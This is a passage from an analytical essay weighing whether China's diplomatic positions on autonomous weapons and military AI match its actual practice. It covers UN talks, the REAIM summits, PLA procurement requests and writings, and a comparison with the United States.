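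Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists criticised the military powers, "particularly Russia and the US". Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, attributes the strongest resistance to the same two countries. These accounts make it hard to describe China as the main obstacle, but they do not prove that the Chinese delegation was helpful, because the decisive bargaining took place behind closed doors.

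Those who see China's position as substantive can point out that China has repeatedly endorsed a treaty in principle and let others block it. Sceptics can answer that Russia's objections also protected China's freedom of action, without harming China's diplomatic standing.

The talks planned for 2027 and 2028 could force China to be more specific. With a definition on paper, China could announce that one of its conditions has been met and say what scope it would accept. Neither Løvold nor Deen reports that China did so in November. Deen quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who says that the states that most want a treaty are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it stays blocked. They would be following the example of the "Oslo Process", in which willing governments wrote a ban on cluster munitions by themselves. China, which insists on the CCW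 and on consensus, would probably stay out.

### The REAIM summits

The REAIM summits are less formal than the CCW. No country has a veto, and each chooses at the end whether to endorse a non-binding document.

| Summit | Endorsements | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
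| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The two countries took different positions at the Seoul summit, although the other two summits suggest that they act together. China sent a delegation to Seoul but would not endorse the "Blueprint for Action", even though the document was non-binding. So China can't be assumed to sign a text just because it is voluntary.

According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, 85 countries attended the meeting in A Coruña. Li Chijiang, an arms control official who led the Chinese delegation, said there that weapons must "always remain under human control" and that countries should stop pursuing absolute military advantage. He also said that China would continue intelligentization while staying out of an AI arms race, but did not explain how others could tell intelligentization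 from an arms race.

Jin Liang, a reporter for the Chinese newspaper Beijing Daily, wrote that China refused to sign because it found principles such as "responsible use" vague and feared that the rules would lock in Western countries' lead. The complaint about vagueness is odd coming from China, since its own 2021 paper is no more precise. Jin was more convincing when he wrote that China is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy the technology without "unreasonable rules". He thought Washington had a similar motive, since it wants to keep its lead, and that both governments doubted whether anyone could verify such rules.

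That is close to an admission that the strategic reading is right, though it comes from a journalist, not the foreign ministry. It also makes China's motive look ordinary, since countries resist rules that would keep them behind or, if they lead, slow them down.

### Nuclear weapons and the "Terminator" warning

When US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. There was no treaty or inspections, and neither side is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The statement also leaves out AI in early-warning systems, which could mislead the people who decide. Still, the two governments identified a specific act that AI must not perform, which neither the 2021 paper nor the 2023 initiative does.

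The agreement did not carry over into UN diplomacy. In December 2025 the General Assembly called for human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. China did not, but the UN's list does not name the states that abstained.

By then Washington had a new administration, whose approach to military AI soon became easy for Beijing to criticise. The Pentagon blacklisted the American company Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the Claude model for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. On 11 March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, warned that a dystopia like the one in the film *The Terminator* "could one day come true". Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026) quotes his list of dangers,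 which includes "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death".

Jiang's warning is broader than any ban his government has proposed. A loitering munition that picks its own target gives an algorithm the power he warned about, yet under the 2022 paper it would remain legal as long as an operator could call it back. If China wrote Jiang's phrase into a treaty, it would have to give up such weapons along with everyone else.

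## Whether China's military practice matches its diplomacy

In July 2026 the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, published an article on "rules warfare" (规则战), the idea that rules now serve as weapons in war as well as limits on it. Saxena discussed the article ten days later in *It's The Rules, Stupid*, published in Eye on China. The PLA Daily writer argues that a country can defeat a rival without firing a shot if it controls the rules the rival must follow. If the country's technical standards become the world's, the rival loses access to markets. If its interpretation of international law prevails, its own actions count as compliance and the rival's count as violations. And if it leads an international institution, it can set the entry requirements, so that the rival must "break rules and be punished, or follow the rules and be subordinated".

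Saxena is cautious about how far the article reflects policy. It appeared in the Military Forum section, which she describes as the PLA's "semi-official intellectual marketplace", where officials with an interest in an idea promote it while it is still taking shape. The author's name, Jun Tan (君潭), seems to be a new pseudonym and probably stands for a group. But she also lists laws that Beijing has already passed to resist foreign legal pressure, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and the Data Security Law of 2021, and finds it "all the more believable" because of them that opinion in Beijing already favors the article's ideas.

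She still thinks the ideas are flawed. If every standards body is a battlefield, the word "war" no longer distinguishes anything. Beijing would also contradict itself if it treated international bodies as instruments of conflict while praising a UN-centred order and helping to fund the World Health Organization and UN peacekeeping. She also thinks publishing the article was self-defeating, because China's rivals can quote it when they urge other countries to distrust Chinese standards. She admits that the PLA Daily doesn't write such pieces mainly for foreigners.

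AI comes up only once, when Saxena lists the Global AI Governance Initiative and China's calls for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons among its efforts to write rules for new fields, alongside its proposals on outer space and data security. This is the closest she has come to reading the AI proposals as strategy, but she does not examine either one. Her policy evidence also consists mostly of defensive measures. A law against foreign sanctions shows that Beijing expects legal conflict, but not that it wrote its AI proposals as legal weapons.

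Applying the theory to AI is therefore an inference, and it fits some proposals better than others. It fits WAICO well because China hosts the organization, common technical standards are among its aims, and its first members signed the founding agreement within about two weeks of the article. It fits the proposed ban on autonomous weapons poorly. A rule can hurt a rival only if the rival would have to break it or change its plans, and China's five-feature definition would leave both the Pentagon and the PLA free to pursue theirs.

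### What intelligentization involves

*What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, a short Takshashila Institution guide from January 2026, describes what the PLA hopes to gain from AI. There is no firm evidence that Saxena wrote it. Her staff page does not list it among her recent posts, and the institution's page for her colleague Adya Madhavan lists several publications on military AI.

Intelligentization would change how the PLA plans a battle as well as the equipment it uses. In its "system-of-systems" theory, an enemy force is a network of sensors, communications and command posts, and the PLA wins by striking the parts that hold the network together. AI would combine data from many sensors during combat, identify those parts and recommend strikes. It could also sort radio signals quickly enough for the PLA to adjust its jamming in real time.

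Rivalry with the United States drives much of this. Yuan writes in *China and AI-Military Integration* that Chinese analysts see AI as a historic chance to "overtake on a curve", which means passing the leader at a moment of change instead of slowly catching up. The PLA Daily author uses the same image for writing new rules. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that the PLA's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed the American military by mid-century.

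Much of the technology comes through military-civil fusion, China's policy of moving technology and people between civilian firms, universities and the armed forces. The Takshashila guide gives the example of university-affiliated researchers who build military language models on top of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The military models take in five kinds of intelligence, including public sources, intercepted signals and satellite images, and write assessments and early warnings for commanders. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes a December 2024 patent application for a system that uses the same five kinds of data, but the applicant is a state-owned defence institute. A patent application shows that somebody designed such a system, not that it works or that commanders use it. However, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*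 reports that several defence companies have won PLA contracts to develop AI tools.

The Takshashila Institution guide warns that expectations exceed what the PLA has demonstrated. PLA authors often treat AI as a shortcut around the force's lack of combat experience, which may hide weaknesses in training, cooperation between the services and campaign design. Junior troops could also come to rely on a chatbot in combat instead of the manuals they learned in peacetime.

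PLA scholars disagree about how much to leave to machines. Wang Ronghui, formerly associated with the PLA's Academy of Armored Forces Engineering, argues that AI makes fighting more efficient but that winning takes human initiative and creativity. Because this argument is about effectiveness rather than law or ethics, it would no longer give commanders a reason to keep people involved if machines became better at improvising.

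### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids, partly to reach companies that have not worked for it before. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They selected the requests from a larger set using keywords and a language model, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves. Most targeting requests concern finding, identifying and tracking targets on land, at sea and in space. Budgets are mostly small and deadlines are often only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA is trying out prototypes.

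These requests conflict with some of China's public positions more than with others.

| China's public position | What the PLA asked for | Is there a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should use AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other states | A deepfake system that draws on material in at least ten languages | Yes, if the PLA uses it abroad |
| States should not seek absolute military advantage | Tools to detect American submarines and counter American space systems | Unclear, since China can say it is catching up |
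| Weapons must stay under human control | Software to find targets, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once | Not on paper, since a person can still give the order |
| There should be no arms race in space | Algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation | Possibly, though the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object under observation |

The PLA's deepfake request is the clearest mismatch with China's diplomacy. The PLA asked for a "fake sample library" of video, audio, images and text, and for software that swaps faces and generates whole scenes with sound. It also asked for tools to detect deepfakes, so some of its interest is defensive, but building a detector does not require such an elaborate system for producing deepfakes. Beijing could also argue that Taiwan, a frequent target of its influence campaigns, is not another state, but that would answer only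 the charge of foreign interference, not disinformation.

Human control is harder to judge because much of what the PLA wants is software that advises people. Such a program might combine satellite images and sonar, rank ten ships by importance and give an officer one minute to choose. The officer makes the final decision, so the program is not an autonomous weapon and the talks in Geneva would barely affect it. The officer would have to overrule the software when it was wrong, but Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA values these systems partly because it distrusts its officers' judgment.

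The study includes no classified documents, found no requests for major weapons systems and leaves most robots and autonomous vehicles for later work. It also cannot show which requests led to working products. The documents are no longer online and the researchers do not cite individual ones, so outsiders cannot easily check their reading. CSET's *China’s AI Arsenal* (2026) lists a companion study of 2,857 contract awards, which are stronger evidence of intent than requests because the PLA had at least chosen a supplier. In an essay summarised in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the same three researchers report that the PLA is testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles.

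### What PLA authors write for each other

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, surveyed about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), published by the US National Defense University, reports that 132 of them discussed military AI. Forty dealt with its use in commanders' decisions, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with influencing people's minds and 10 with awareness of the battlefield.

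Many of the authors worry about the same things as their American counterparts. They warn that unmanned weapons could slip out of control or start a war by accident, and that fighting could move faster than political leaders can follow. Some want a human "in the loop" because a machine does not understand the laws of war. The authors were writing in Chinese for soldiers, not diplomats, so their warnings are good evidence for the substantive reading and show that the phrase "human control" is not meant only for foreign audiences.

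But the same newspaper carried forecasts in which AI first helps commanders, then writes whole operational plans, and finally dominates decisions from planning through combat. Other authors acknowledge AI's current limits but argue that enough data and computing power will overcome them. Takagi sums up the PLA's vision in the saying that first-class armies design war and second-class armies respond to it. An army with that ambition may want human control only until machines become more reliable.

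### Bad faith, hedging or separate institutions

Building AI weapons while proposing rules for them does not prove bad faith, because the weapons may be legal under those rules, as most Chinese ones would be. A sceptic could reply that Beijing wrote the rules to fit the weapons, and some of the evidence supports this. Jinghan Zeng, a professor at Lancaster University, told a House of Lords committee in September 2023 that China had used the five features since 2018 and that "the bar has been set too high", because no known weapon meets them all (transcript, AI in Weapons Systems Committee, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023).

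Zeng also cited the PLA's 2011 dictionary, which defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That would cover many loitering munitions, so the diplomats chose a much narrower definition than the one the military already had. The two definitions serve different purposes, however, because the diplomats were describing what to ban.

Zeng prefers another explanation. He told the committee that China "is not a unitary actor" and that he saw a slight tension between its diplomatic and military agendas. Diplomats want China to lead in setting norms, while some in the armed forces want as few restrictions as possible. Within the PLA, some argue that removing people from decisions is the only way to gain an edge over the United States. Others want to keep human control, and the Party has its own reason to support them, because it selects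 and trains soldiers for political loyalty and nobody knows how to do the same for a machine.

That concern could make Chinese support for human control last, since human control protects the Party's own power. But the concern is more about obedience than restraint, so a swarm that chose its own targets could satisfy the Party as long as it obeyed orders to attack and to stop.

China's position may be vague because separate institutions handle diplomacy and the military, but its leaders are still responsible for it. Xi announced the 2023 initiative and also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, so he could order the armed forces to follow the diplomats' principles. Zeng knew of no public Chinese law or regulation specifically on autonomous weapons, although the PLA was rewriting its general rules on testing and buying equipment at the time.

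A third possibility is hedging, in which a government sincerely wants limits on a weapon but still builds it because giving it up alone would leave the country exposed. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, explains the US–China rivalry in roughly these terms. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) applies the "security dilemma", a concept from the American political scientist John Herz. When no higher authority can protect states, each one arms for its own safety, which frightens the others and leaves everyone less secure.

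The submarine requests are an example of this. China wants to detect American submarines because they could threaten its fleet in a war over Taiwan. In response, Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington invest in deception and in ways to defeat Chinese sensors. Doing so would give the PLA a reason to ask for better software.

Xiao proposes modest steps that would not require either side to give up any weapons. The two governments would state which areas are too sensitive for cooperation and stop expanding them, work together on safety principles and best practices, and keep official channels open during a crisis. Xiao cites the understanding between Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons as a precedent.

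Xiao's account is uneven because it describes American export controls and blacklists in detail but mentions China's military rise only in passing. The security dilemma also explains tensions best when both sides mainly want to be safe. Zeng told the Lords that most of China's military strategy and resources are devoted to Taiwan. If Beijing is preparing to take the island by force, Taiwan and the United States have reason to fear the PLA even if they understand its intentions perfectly.

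### The same test for the United States

The United States has also developed AI weapons while endorsing principles, so if this is proof of bad faith, it applies to both countries. The United States endorsed the REAIM documents of 2023 and 2024 and in the same period began Replicator, which NDTV's *'AI-Enabled' Soldiers?* describes as an effort to field thousands of autonomous systems quickly. Its armed forces also use the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help commanders make decisions, much as the PLA hopes its own software will.

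The United States does better on published rules. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not a person's approval for every strike. Outsiders can at least compare American programmes with the directive, while for China they have only diplomatic statements and general military regulations.

By late 2026 Washington was also making fewer promises at the REAIM summits and the UN. The gap between what it says and what it builds has narrowed only because it promises less. A government that openly rejects limits would do well on a test that looks only for hypocrisy.

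Each country's conduct also gives the other an excuse to reject international rules. Zeng warned the committee that if China stayed outside such rules, Americans would ask why they should accept any. Chinese officers can make the same argument about the United States. Probasco and colleagues still recommend talks on AI that supports military decisions. They think binding commitments are unlikely but hope for shared norms and minimum technical standards.

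It would be fairer to judge both countries by whether their stated principles ever change their weapons. If the PLA began to require a reliable abort function in its strike drones, and rejected cheaper or faster models without one, the diplomats' statements about human control would have had an effect. Some evidence of this could appear in the kind of procurement records that now show what the PLA wants to build.
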